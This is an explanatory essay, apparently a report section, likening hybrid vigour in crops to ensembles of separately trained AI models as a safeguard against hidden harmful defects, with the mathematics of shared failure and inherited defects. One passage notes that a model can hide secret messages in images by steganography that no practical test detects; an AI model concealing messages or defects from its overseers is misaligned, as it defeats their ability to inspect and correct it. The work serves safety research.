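# Masking hidden defects by combining independently trained AI models: the genetic analogy and the effect of shared ancestry

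## How crossing two inbred lines hides their defects

An AI model can have a hidden defect, a harmful behaviour that it shows only on some inputs and that ordinary testing has not revealed. One possible safeguard is to train several models separately and combine their outputs on the same input, in the hope that the correct outputs will mask the harmful one. Whether this works depends largely on whether the models fail on the same inputs, and models that share a base model, training data or a training method may well do so.

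Plant breeders have worked with a similar effect for over a century. Inbred maize is weak because inbreeding exposes harmful genes. Crossing two weak lines often produces vigorous offspring, mainly because each parent supplies working copies of genes that do not work in the other. The benefit tends to shrink when the parents are closely related, since relatives carry many of the same faults. There seems to be no literature comparing hybrids with groups of AI models, and some parts of the comparison hold much better than others, so this section explains the biology first.

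### Two copies of every gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a working part of an organism, often a protein. Most genes exist in several versions, called alleles. Most plants and animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. An organism is homozygous for a gene if its two copies are the same allele, and heterozygous if they differ.

A recessive defect shows only when both copies of a gene carry it, whereas a dominant defect needs only one. The standard illustration is Gregor Mendel's cross of tall and dwarf peas. White's *Inheritance Studies in Pisum. III. The Inheritance of Height in Peas* gives the figures. Every plant in the first generation was at least as tall as the tall parent. When those plants fertilised themselves, they produced 787 tall plants and 277 dwarfs, or a little more than one dwarf in every four plants. Each first-generation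 plant carried an unchanged dwarf allele, masked by a tall one. It passed on either allele with equal chance, so about a quarter of the offspring received two dwarf alleles.

A broken gene for an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) usually yields no enzyme or a useless one. Many defects are recessive because a single working copy of the gene often keeps the reaction running at close to its normal rate (Charlesworth and Willis, 2009).

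An inbred line comes from many generations of self-fertilisation or mating between close relatives. Each round of self-fertilisation halves the share of genes that are heterozygous, meaning that their two copies differ, so after six rounds fewer than 2% of the originally heterozygous genes are still heterozygous. The plants become nearly identical to one another, and any recessive defects the line has kept become visible.

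### The cross, worked through

In the genes A and B, a capital letter stands for a working copy and a small letter for a recessive broken one. The first line is AAbb, so its gene A works and its gene B does not. The second is aaBB, so its broken gene is A. The first line's eggs and pollen all carry Ab and the second's all carry aB, so every offspring of the cross is AaBb. The offspring have one working copy of each gene, and if one is enough, they are normal in both respects, although neither parent was.

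Now suppose that both lines have a broken gene A. The damage may be at different points in the gene, so call the two versions a₁ and a₂. Crossing a₁a₁BB with a₂a₂BB gives a₁a₂BB. The offspring have two different copies of gene A, but neither works, so the defect shows.

Geneticists use this contrast in the complementation test, in which they cross two lines that have the same recessive defect. If the offspring are normal, the mutations causing the defect are in different genes, and the lines are said to complement each other; if the offspring are defective, the mutations are in the same gene. The test doesn't require knowing what either gene does. It has exceptions, because two damaged copies of one gene sometimes partly compensate for each other.

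Real crosses of this kind go back to the early years of genetics. The British researchers Keeble and Pellew crossed two half-dwarf peas, one with thick stems but short gaps between the leaves, the other with long gaps but thin stems. The hybrids had thick stems and long gaps, and stood seven to eight feet tall. E. M. East found much the same with colour in maize, in a 1913 paper reprinted in the Bussey Institution's *Contributions from the Laboratory of Genetics* (1919). Red seeds need two factors, which East labelled R and C, and a plant without either one has white seeds. East crossed white-seeded plants from different families. Where the parents lacked different factors, white crossed with white gave colour, and East collected about 60,000 red or purple seeds. (The coloured layer of a maize seed has two maternal copies of each gene and one paternal copy, but the reasoning is the same.)

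Masking a defect does not repair it. When Keeble and Pellew let their tall hybrids fertilise themselves, 78 of the 192 offspring lacked at least one of the two factors for height, compared with the 84 expected in theory.

Wild fruit flies show how well masking can work between unrelated individuals. According to Charlesworth and Willis, about 30% of second or third chromosomes taken from wild males kill a fly that has two identical copies. Offspring that inherit two such lethal chromosomes from different wild flies almost always live, because each lethal mutation is rare and the mutations lie in many different genes, so two flies seldom carry the same one.

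### Heterosis and inbreeding depression

Inbreeding depression is the reduced survival and fertility of the offspring of related parents. Researchers often measure it as δ = (w_X − w_S)/w_X, where w_X is the performance of outcrossed offspring and w_S that of self-fertilised offspring. A δ of 0.5 means that selfing has halved performance. In plants that normally outcross, a single generation of selfing often reduces performance by more than half. In fruit flies, making one whole chromosome homozygous cut lifetime fitness by about 84% on average, even excluding lethal chromosomes.

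Heterosis, or hybrid vigour, is the recovery of vigour that occurs when breeders cross inbred lines. *90 Years Ago* (Crow, 1998) traces its use in agriculture to a 1908 paper by George Harrison Shull, who found that inbred maize lost yield and vigour and that crossing two inbred lines restored both at once. Many of the hybrids outyielded the varieties their inbred parents came from. Hybrids rose from less than 10% of Iowa's maize in 1935 to well over 90% four years later. Hybrid rice followed, and in China it yields 20–30% more than conventional varieties, according to the 2025 review *Quantitative Insights into the Genetic Mechanisms of Crop Heterosis*.

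Researchers define heterosis in two ways. Some require a hybrid to outperform the average of its parents, which the maize geneticist Richey, in *Heterosis*, called a very common definition. Others require it to outperform the better parent. By Richey's reasoning, a hybrid meets the easier definition if it has fewer exposed defects than its parents have on average, even if it has no fewer than the better parent.

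### What makes hybrids vigorous

The dominance account of heterosis extends the AaBb cross to a whole genome. Each inbred parent has many slightly harmful recessive alleles, but the other parent has working copies of most of those genes, so the hybrid shows few of either parent's defects. Keeble and Pellew proposed this in 1910 based on their work with peas, and Bruce proposed a mathematical version the same year.

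Early critics raised two objections to the idea that recessive defects alone explain the advantage of hybrids, but both are weak if many genes are involved. They argued that a breeder should eventually be able to produce an inbred line that had no defects and matched any hybrid, which nobody had done. They also expected the second generation from a hybrid to show a lopsided spread of yields, which it did not. To see why a defect-free line is so hard to produce, suppose that two lines differ at 30 genes that are inherited independently. An inbred line bred from their hybrid has a one-half chance of getting the working version of each gene, so its chance of getting all 30 is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes on a chromosome to be inherited together, lowers the odds further wherever a working gene sits beside a broken one.

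The main rival explanation is overdominance, the idea that having two different copies of a gene is an advantage in itself. A plant with alleles A₁ and A₂ does better than one with two copies of either. Neither allele needs to be defective, and no inbred line can match the hybrid, however carefully breeders purge its defects. Overdominance gained support in the 1940s from a calculation that, at the mutation rates then accepted, removing recessive defects could raise yields at most about 5% above the original varieties. The best hybrids beat those varieties by 15–20%. Later, higher estimates of the mutation rate weakened the argument.

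An experiment by G. F. Sprague did more to settle whether dominance or overdominance was the main cause. Sprague's group took two maize populations and, in repeated three-year rounds, selected each for how well it performed in crosses with a single inbred line, the tester. If overdominance were the main cause, both populations would accumulate alleles that paired well with the tester's, so they would grow more alike and produce steadily worse hybrids when crossed with each other. If dominance were the main cause, both would accumulate good working alleles and their hybrids would improve. The hybrids did improve, and both populations also did better in crosses with other testers. Crow, who once preferred overdominance, considers this strong evidence for dominance and now regards it as the major explanation.

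Part of the confusion came from pseudo-overdominance. Suppose one chromosome carries Ab and its partner aB, with the two genes so close together that they nearly always pass to offspring as a unit. Measured as a whole, the region looks like a single gene whose mixed form is best, but the effect comes from ordinary masking at two genes. In a well-known maize cross, all but one of the more than ten chromosome regions that affected yield appeared overdominant. When researchers mapped the region with the largest effect more finely, they found at least two linked regions with recessive defects on opposite chromosomes. Charlesworth and Willis think most apparent overdominance is of this kind, though they grant that few studies have had the resolution to prove it.

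Interaction between genes, or epistasis, can also produce heterosis, sometimes without a defective gene. Charlesworth and Willis give an example in which neither parent has a defect to mask and a plant's seed count is its number of flowers times the seeds per flower. One parent has 3 flowers with 1 seed each, and the other has 1 flower with 3 seeds, so each produces 3 seeds. A hybrid that is average on both traits has 2 flowers with 2 seeds each, so it produces 4 seeds, more than either parent.

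The dominance account still has critics. The 2025 review *Heterosis in wheat* notes that breeders have improved maize inbreds for decades. Better inbreds should have fewer defects to mask, so the gain from crossing them should have shrunk, but it has stayed about the same. Charlesworth and Willis answered a similar argument in 2009 by noting that breeders selected for the yield of the hybrids, and that mildly harmful mutations take hundreds or thousands of generations to purge. Their reply is reasonable, but it also means that yield records alone could hardly refute the dominance account. Many geneticists now draw on dominance, overdominance and epistasis together, according to another 2025 review, *Unraveling novel mechanisms controlling heterosis in seeds*.

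### A test in yeast

Baker's yeast allows a broader test than maize because a laboratory can make and measure hundreds of hybrids. Geneticists crossed 16 strains in every possible pairing, which gave 120 hybrids, and measured how fast each grew under five conditions. They counted a hybrid as heterotic only if it clearly outgrew its faster parent. Hybrids were heterotic in 35% of the combinations of hybrid and condition, and 83% of the hybrids were heterotic in at least one condition.

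If masking were the main cause of heterosis, hybrids of distantly related parents should show more of it, because those parents share fewer defects. The yeast data showed almost no sign of this. The correlation between the parents' genetic distance and the hybrid's advantage was never higher than 0.26, and it differed reliably from zero in only two of the five conditions. Of two closely related strains from Malaysia, one was a parent in 14 heterotic combinations and the other in 38.

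Other results did fit masking. Slow-growing strains, which probably have more defects to cover, produced more heterotic hybrids than fast-growing ones, with a correlation of 0.78. The researchers also crossed the offspring of two hybrids back to the original parents. This backcross leaves only half of the hybrid's mixed genes mixed, so if masking explained the hybrid's advantage, about half of that advantage should survive. This was roughly true in three of four tests for one hybrid and one of four for the other, whose advantage disappeared altogether in one test. The team concluded that masking, overdominance and epistasis all contribute, sometimes within a single hybrid. In *Genes with a Combination of Over-Dominant and Epistatic Effects Underlie Heterosis*, Shapira and David (2016) later mapped 803 candidate locations in the same 120 hybrids and tested five of them. They described overdominant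 and epistatic effects.

The 35% figure may not generalize. An earlier count from the same collection, with partly different strains, growth conditions and methods, came to less than 5%. Bernardes, in a workshop abstract, reports widespread heterosis in crosses between domesticated and wild yeasts but none between wild populations of the same species, and warns that using parents grown from single spores, as the 120-hybrid experiment did, may inflate the measurement. The weak link with genetic distance matters most for AI models, because it means that the overall difference between two parents is a poor guide to whether their defects differ.

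### Recent evidence from maize and potato

Researchers can now observe some of this masking in maize. *Regulation of heterosis-associated gene expression complementation in maize hybrids* (Pitz, Baldauf and colleagues, 2025) measured which genes were active in the young roots of two standard inbred lines, B73 and Mo17, and of their hybrids. Each parent had about 22,650 active genes. The hybrids had roughly 700 more than the parental average, because many genes silent in one parent are active in the other and stay active in the hybrid.

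How much these extra genes contribute to vigour is less clear. Pitz and colleagues crossed a large set of inbred lines descended from B73 and Mo17 back to each of those two lines, and tested how well the number of rescued genes predicted heterosis in four root traits. The number accounted for 12–29% of the variation in heterosis in the crosses with B73, but at most 9% in the crosses with Mo17. For two traits in the Mo17 crosses the figure was negative, meaning the statistical model did better without the gene count.

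The connection with yield is also real but weak. In hybrids from several decades of breeding, *Dynamics of Gene and Allelic Expression During Modern Hybrid Maize Breeding* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.25 between grain yield and the number of harmful alleles that a working copy from the other parent covers, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in yield. The number of covered alleles has risen over the years while the total number of harmful alleles has fallen somewhat, so breeders seem to have both removed defects and hidden them.

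Unrelated inbred potato lines share an estimated 20–30% of their harmful mutations, according to the 2026 review *Inbreeding depression in diploid potato*. A hybrid can mask the rest, but it inherits two harmful copies of any mutation its parents share. Breeders therefore keep separate breeding pools, called heterotic groups, whose lines tend to have different defects, and they cross lines from different pools.

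Extra copies of a gene do not guarantee more masking by simple dominance. Most commercial potatoes have four copies of each gene, but *Genomic constraint and hypervariability correlate with fitness effects in elite tetraploid potato* (2026) did not find the pattern in them that simple dominance produces in maize hybrids. Other forms of complementation may replace simple dominance in these potatoes.

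### Where masking fails

Crossing doesn't hide a dominant defect, because one bad copy is enough to cause harm. Photographs in *Interactions of dominant dwarf mutants*, from the public maize genetics database MaizeGDB, show crosses between plants that each carry one copy of a dominant dwarfing mutation. Offspring that inherit both mutations are dwarfed too. In one cross they are smaller than siblings with only one of the mutations, and in another the dwarfing is extreme.

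One working copy is also not always enough. Serious loss-of-function mutations are often almost fully recessive, but mild ones are often only partly so. For mild mutations, Charlesworth and Willis put the fitness of a heterozygote at 5–25% above the average of the two homozygotes. Sometimes there is no second copy. Male fruit flies have a single X chromosome, so a lethal mutation on it kills the males that inherit it and soon vanishes from the population. Lethal mutations on the other chromosomes persist because a working second copy hides them from natural selection.

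In 1970 a leaf blight spread through much of the American corn belt and helped pull the national maize yield down from 84 to 72 bushels per acre. Most of the maize was susceptible because it had "Texas cytoplasm", a type of cell material that also makes plants male-sterile. Seed producers had come to rely on it because it saved the labour of removing tassels by hand, and by 1970 more than 85% of the country's maize had it. These plants were hybrids, with two different copies of a great many genes, but crossing had not varied their cytoplasm, which seeds inherit only from the mother.

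Parents can also be too different. In outbreeding depression, a cross between separate populations or species gives offspring that do worse than their parents, because each lineage has built up genetic changes that work well together but clash with the other's. The harm appears in the first generation if the clashing alleles are dominant, as in some cotton hybrids, and in the second if they are recessive. A clash may sometimes help. *Heterosis as a consequence of regulatory incompatibility* (2017) describes a hybrid of two yeast species that shows clear heterosis in growth even though its gene regulation is disturbed in several ways, and proposes that the disturbance may be part of the reason.

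### From hybrids to ensembles

An ensemble is a set of AI models, called members, that all answer the same input. A combination rule, such as a majority vote, a veto or an average, turns their outputs into one result. Members may differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, including the starting weights (the initial values of the model's adjustable numbers) and the order of the data. They may also descend from a common base model, which is a model trained on general data that developers train further to make other models.

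| Genetics | Ensemble | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inbred parent | Member | Loosely: a plant has two copies of each gene, a model has one set of weights |
| Hybrid | Ensemble | Loosely: a hybrid is a single organism, while members run side by side |
| Parents with defects in different genes | Members that fail on different inputs | Exactly, if one correct member is enough |
| Parents with defects in the same gene | Members that fail on the same input | Exactly, if one correct member is enough |
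| Common ancestor | Same starting weights, base model, data, training method or teacher model | Loosely: models can inherit from several sources at once |
| Dominance of the working copy | Combination rule | Poorly: cell chemistry provides dominance, designers have to provide the rule |

The last row shows the main difference. In a cell, the broken copy of a gene typically makes no useful enzyme and the working copy makes enough for the reaction to run, so the cell does not have to identify which copy works. A defective model usually still returns an output, which may be fluent and convincing, and when two members disagree, the disagreement alone does not reveal which is wrong. Whether one member's defect stays hidden, as a recessive one would, or spoils the whole result, as a dominant one would, depends on the combination rule that the designers choose.

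## The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose the combination rule gives a correct result whenever at least one member is correct. The ensemble then fails only on inputs where every member fails. The share of such inputs is the co-failure rate, β. Even an imperfect rule cannot have an accuracy above 1 − β if it always returns one of the members' answers, as Chen showed in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). The co-failure rate depends on how often each member fails and how much their failures overlap.

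### Two members

If two members each fail on a share p of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on a share p² of inputs. Two such members with a 1% failure rate would both fail on one input in 10,000.

The error correlation ρ measures how far the failures coincide beyond chance. To calculate it, give each member a score of 1 on every input where it fails and 0 elsewhere. The covariance of the two scores is the share of inputs on which both members fail, minus the p² that chance would produce. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p), the variance of each score, gives ρ. Rearranging gives the joint failure rate:

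P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The chance that both members fail on an input is p² when ρ = 0 and p when ρ = 1, in which case the second member contributes nothing. When one member has failed on an input, the chance that the other fails too is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ if failures are rare.

Members seldom fail equally often. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

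P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The joint failure rate cannot exceed the lower of the two members' failure rates, which limits how high ρ can be. Two members that fail on 10% and 5% of inputs fail together on 0.5% if their failures are independent, and on 5% at most. At that maximum, the weaker member fails on every input where the stronger one fails, yet ρ is only about 0.69.

A less correlated partner can still raise the joint failure rate if it fails more often on its own. Two members that each fail on 1% of inputs, with ρ = 0.3, fail together on 0.31%. Replacing one of them with a member that fails on 5% raises the joint rate to 0.38%, even if ρ falls to 0.15.

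### The same formula in genetics

The geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a measure of inbreeding in his 1922 paper *Coefficients of Inbreeding and Relationship*. Raymond Pearl had earlier measured inbreeding by counting how many ancestors a pedigree lacks because the same animals appear in it more than once. Wright objected that very different pedigrees can give the same count. If double first cousins mate generation after generation, each animal has only four ancestors in every distant generation, and the line eventually becomes homozygous for every gene. An animal whose parents come from two separate lines, each maintained by brother-sister mating, also has four ancestors per generation, but it is heterozygous for as many genes as possible.

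Wright's inbreeding coefficient, F, is the correlation between the egg and the sperm that unite to form an animal. It is 0 under random mating and 1 when every gene is homozygous. Haldane and Moshinsky, Cotterman, and Malécot later derived F from the rules of probability alone, according to the lecture notes *Popgen3 Inbreeding*. In that version, F is the probability that an individual's two copies of a gene descend from one ancestral copy.

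The second definition makes the formula easy to derive. Suppose that a share q of the copies of a gene in a population are broken. With probability F, an individual's two copies descend from the same ancestral copy, and both are broken with probability q. Otherwise the copies are unrelated, and both are broken with probability q². Adding the two cases gives

P(both copies broken) = Fq + (1 − F)q² = q² + Fq(1 − q)

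This is the joint-failure formula, with q in place of p and F in place of ρ. The match is exact because F and ρ are both correlations between two things that either work or do not. Across many genes with the same q, the genetic formula gives the share of genes for which an individual has no working copy, just as the ensemble formula gives the share of inputs on which two members are both wrong.

Breeders can calculate F from a pedigree before an animal is born. A parent passes on each of its two copies with probability one half, so every line of descent connecting the parents through a common ancestor adds (1/2)^(n + n′ + 1) to F, where n and n′ are the numbers of generations from the two parents back to that ancestor. An ancestor that is itself inbred adds more. First cousins share two grandparents, who are two generations back from each cousin. Each grandparent adds 1/32, so the cousins'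 child has F = 1/16.

Distant ancestors add very little to the inbreeding coefficient, F. Wright calculated an F of 0.469 for Comet, a bull whose parents were father and daughter. The daughter's mother was also the father's mother. Tracing the pedigree back to the start of the herd book raised F only to 0.471.

No comparable rule exists for AI models. Further training does not discard a random half of what a base model has learned, so a family tree of models does not give a value for ρ. Two models may also have a low ρ for one kind of failure and a high ρ for another, whereas a pedigree gives the same expected F for most genes.

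### Why correlation matters most for rare defects

Dividing the joint failure rate by p² shows how many times more often two members fail together than they would if independent. This ratio, which *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) calls the dependency factor, is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. It grows quickly as p falls.

| Failure rate of each member | Both fail, ρ = 0 | Both fail, ρ = 0.3 | Dependency factor |
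|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.153 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00003 | about 3,000 |

A correlation of 0.3 hardly matters for members that fail on a third of all inputs, but for members that fail on one input in 10,000, assuming independence underestimates the rate of shared failure by a factor of 3,000. Hidden defects are more likely to resemble the bottom rows, because testing would probably have revealed a common defect.

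The second member still helps in the bottom rows. At p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, it cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.31%, removing about two-thirds of the failures, whereas an independent second member would remove 99%.

Geneticists see this pattern in the children of first cousins. With F = 1/16 and q = 0.01, such a child is about 7 times as likely as other children to have two broken copies. A worked example in the Atlas of Genetics and Cytogenetics in Oncology and Haematology gives a factor of 626 for a rarer allele, with q = 0.0001. If half of all copies are broken (q = 0.5), the factor is only 1.06.

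### Why independent teams still fail together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared failure decades before AI ensembles. For systems such as flight controls, some proposed that several teams write the same program separately, and that the system run every version on the same input and take a majority vote. They hoped separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even when teams work entirely separately, their programs' failures are not normally independent.

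Their model starts from all the programs that teams might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. Two teams that work independently amount to two random draws from this population, so for a given input both programs fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

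P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Here p is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure rate of a single program. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Whenever difficulty varies, the probability that two programs fail together is greater than p², even though no team has copied from another.

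Suppose that half of all inputs have a difficulty of 0.4 and half a difficulty of 0.6. A single program fails half the time. Two programs both fail with probability 0.16 on the easier inputs and 0.36 on the harder ones, which averages 0.26. If their failures were independent across all inputs, the probability would be 0.25. It is higher because when the first program fails, the input is more likely to be one of the harder ones, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

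The effect can be far larger when most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. One input accounts for 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.0000336. The true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

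That rate is an average over all the pairs that teams might produce, and individual pairs can differ widely from it. In the example, two of the four programs never fail on the same input, while the other two fail on exactly the same inputs and so are no better as a pair than either is alone.

Difficulty can vary between inputs even when the programmers' mistakes have nothing in common. Bishop describes programs that give a positive output if any one of several conditions holds. An error in calculating one condition then affects the output only when all the other conditions are false. If the others are all false on 5% of inputs, unrelated errors in two programs can affect the output only on that 5%. The programs then fail together about 20 times as often as they would if they failed independently, however common the errors are.

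Eckhardt and Lee also examined what happens as the number of programs grows. They had no measurements of how difficulty varies across inputs, so they chose plausible distributions. In one, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes 17 programs.

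Adding programs can also make a majority vote less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, a larger panel is more likely to have a majority that fails on it. As the panel grows, its failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all possible programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven programs do better than any larger number.

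The mathematical model fits especially well when AI models differ only in their random seed. Each training run is a random draw from the models that the same data and method can produce. If some inputs are harder than others for such models, they will tend to fail on the same inputs, however carefully the developers keep the runs separate.

### The Wahlund effect

Population geneticists already knew the variance term. In 1928 Sten Wahlund described what happens when a population consists of groups that do not mix. Suppose two villages are the same size, and people choose partners at random within their own village. In one village 40% of the copies of a gene are broken, and in the other 60%. The share of people with two broken copies is 16% in the first and 36% in the second, or 26% overall. A geneticist who treated the villages as one population, with half of all copies broken, would expect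 25%.

This is the same calculation as in the example with two levels of difficulty, so the numbers are the same. Villages correspond to inputs, the share of broken copies in a village to the difficulty of an input, and random mating within a village to independent development. In both cases the excess is the variance, here 0.01. Dividing it by q(1 − q), or 0.25, gives F = 0.04, even though nobody in either village prefers relatives as mates. The same division turns Eckhardt and Lee's variance into a correlation, ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.64 in the example with five inputs.

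Two models may fail together because both inherited a defect from the same base model, or because some inputs are hard for any model. The correlation between their failures, ρ, does not by itself distinguish these causes. But replacing one model with an unrelated one can remove only the part of the correlation that comes from shared ancestry.

### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. For one program from each method, the joint failure rate is

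P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that method A has a difficulty of 0.4 on half the inputs and 0.6 on the rest, and that method B has the reverse. Each program still fails half the time, but the probability that both fail on any given input is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 expected under independence.

Crossbreeding again follows a closely matching pattern. *Heterosis and Outbreeding Depression* (Walsh, Visscher and Lynch, 2021) shows that, when dominance is the only interaction, each gene's contribution to heterosis grows with the square of the difference in its allele frequencies between the two parent populations, so halving the difference cuts the contribution to a quarter.

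The same square appears in Littlewood and Miller's model. A mixed pair's joint failure rate is lower than the average of the joint rates for two A programs and for two B programs, by half the mean squared difference between θ_A and θ_B. Mixing therefore beats the average of the unmixed pairs whenever the difficulties differ at all, even if their covariance is positive.

A mixed pair does not always beat the better unmixed pair. Suppose that method A never fails on half the inputs and fails on the other half with probability 0.02, while method B fails with probability 0.5 on the first half and 0.1 on the second. The covariance between their failure probabilities is negative, but both programs in a mixed pair fail on 0.1% of inputs, while two programs from method A both fail on only 0.02%. The mixed pair does worse because method B is too unreliable for its different weaknesses to compensate.

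Littlewood and Miller found that when the available methods are equally good and one correct program is enough, the best choice is to use all the methods as evenly as possible. With five programs and methods A, B and C, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC. This result does not always hold for majority voting. For some sets of methods, two-out-of-three voting works better with three programs from one method than with one from each.

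Negative correlation has occurred in real software. Bishop reports pairs of faults in which one program failed only by outputting 1 when the correct value was 0, and the other only by outputting 0 when the correct value was 1, so the two could never fail on the same input. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Negative correlation also adds little when defects are rare. If each member fails on 1% of inputs, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.01, which reduces the joint failure rate from one in 10,000 under independence to zero.

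### Defects that every member inherits

Some defects may be present in every member because all of them descend from the same base model or learned from the same data. Let c be the share of inputs on which such a defect makes every member fail. On the remaining inputs, let each member fail independently with probability r. With k members,

β = c + (1 − c)r^k

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but β never falls below c. In the same way, crossing could not protect most American maize from the 1970 blight, because the plants shared the Texas cytoplasm.

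Suppose c = 0.003 and r = 0.007. Each member then fails on about 1% of inputs, and the correlation between any two is about 0.3, as in the third row of the earlier table. A second member reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.305%. A third reduces it to 0.30003%, and adding more members barely lowers it further. Three independent members with the same individual failure rate would fail together on only one input in a million.

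An unrelated third member would lower β much more. If it also failed on 1% of inputs, but independently of the other two, β would fall from 0.305% to 0.003%. This is a best case, because Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

The inherited defect is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which a share c of inputs has a difficulty of exactly 1. Whether difficulty reaches 1 matters a lot for large ensembles. Chen compares the inherited-defect model with a standard statistical model of correlated failures, the single-factor Gaussian copula, in which difficulty varies smoothly and may come close to 1 without reaching it. With the same p and ρ, the two models give the same results for two members. As members are added, β falls towards zero in the copula but stays at or above c in the inherited-defect model.

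### The effective number of members

Another common measure expresses correlation as a loss of members. Suppose that the members give numerical scores and the combination rule averages them. Averaging k independent scores divides the variance of the error by k. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k of its original value. The average is then as precise as one taken over

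k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent scores. This is the effective number of members. At ρ = 0.3, three members are worth about 1.9 independent ones and nine are worth about 2.6. However many are added, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 3.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine AI judges and found an effective number of about two.

The effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, but it can badly understate the risk that all members fail together. In the example with the inherited defect, three members have an effective number of about 1.9. If they behaved like 1.9 independent members that each failed on 1% of inputs, their co-failure rate would be 0.01^1.9, or about 0.016%. The actual rate is 0.3%, nearly 19 times higher.

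### Why ρ does not determine β for three members

For two members, the failure rates and ρ determine β completely. This is no longer true for three. Consider two ensembles, each with three members that fail on half of all inputs. Divide the inputs into four equal groups:

| Group of inputs | Members that fail in the first ensemble | Members that fail in the second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
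| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | B and C |

In both ensembles, each member fails in two of the four groups, so p = 1/2. Any two members fail together in one group, which is a quarter of inputs and equals p², so every pair is independent (ρ = 0). But β is 1/4 in the first ensemble and 0 in the second, and it would be 1/8 if the three members were fully independent. All three cases have the same failure rates and correlations, and an effective number of three.

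The ensemble with the lowest β is also the worst under a majority vote. In three of its four groups, at least two members fail, so the majority is wrong on 75% of inputs, compared with 25% for the first ensemble.

Chen notes that, by a classical result in probability, no statistic based on pairs can determine how often all members fail together when there are three or more. The problem does not arise in maize, which has two copies of each gene, so F is enough. In a potato, which has four copies, a coefficient that describes only pairs of copies could not determine how often all four are defective.

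The gap matters for rare defects too. Suppose three members each fail on 1% of inputs and ρ = 0.3 for every pair, so any two fail together on 0.31% of inputs. The third member might fail on every input where the other two both fail, making β 0.31%, or on none of them, making β zero. The correlations are the same in both cases, so a tester has to count the inputs on which all three members fail to tell the cases apart. This takes more test inputs when the defect is rarer.

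## The case that separate training is enough to mask most defects

Proving that a particular model has no hidden defect is hard. It may be more realistic to expect that, out of several independently developed models, some are sound, even if nobody knows which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) base their argument in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* on this comparison. Engineers already rely on the same expectation in replicated servers and redundant memory, which keep working when some components fail, although nobody knows in advance which will.

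Even with better inspectors, inspection would also miss some defects. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image (steganography), and with some schemes no practical test of the image can detect the message. A security hole planted in a long program can be just as hard to find. For defects like these, comparing several models may reveal something that examining a single output cannot.

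### Votes among programs and image classifiers

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, which means running several separately written versions of a program and voting on the output. In Avizienis's later reliability model, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of versions, provided that each version rarely fails and failures are independent. Knight and Leveson tested the independence condition in 1986 and found that it did not hold.

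Voting can still help when failures overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of programmers. It tested 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a majority vote among three programs failed on an average of 131, across all 17,296 possible trios. Voting therefore removed about two-thirds of the failures, and 68% of the trios never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs.

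With neural networks, the easiest way to get several versions is to repeat the same training with different random seeds. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, examined how much these networks differ when classifying photographs. Snapshots from a single training run gave similar labels. Networks that started from different random weights disagreed much more often, with similar accuracy. Slightly altered copies of one trained network could not match this combination of accuracy and disagreement, and the gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes five networks as a common choice for an ensemble. Adding more brings diminishing returns, while the computation required rises in proportion to the number of networks.

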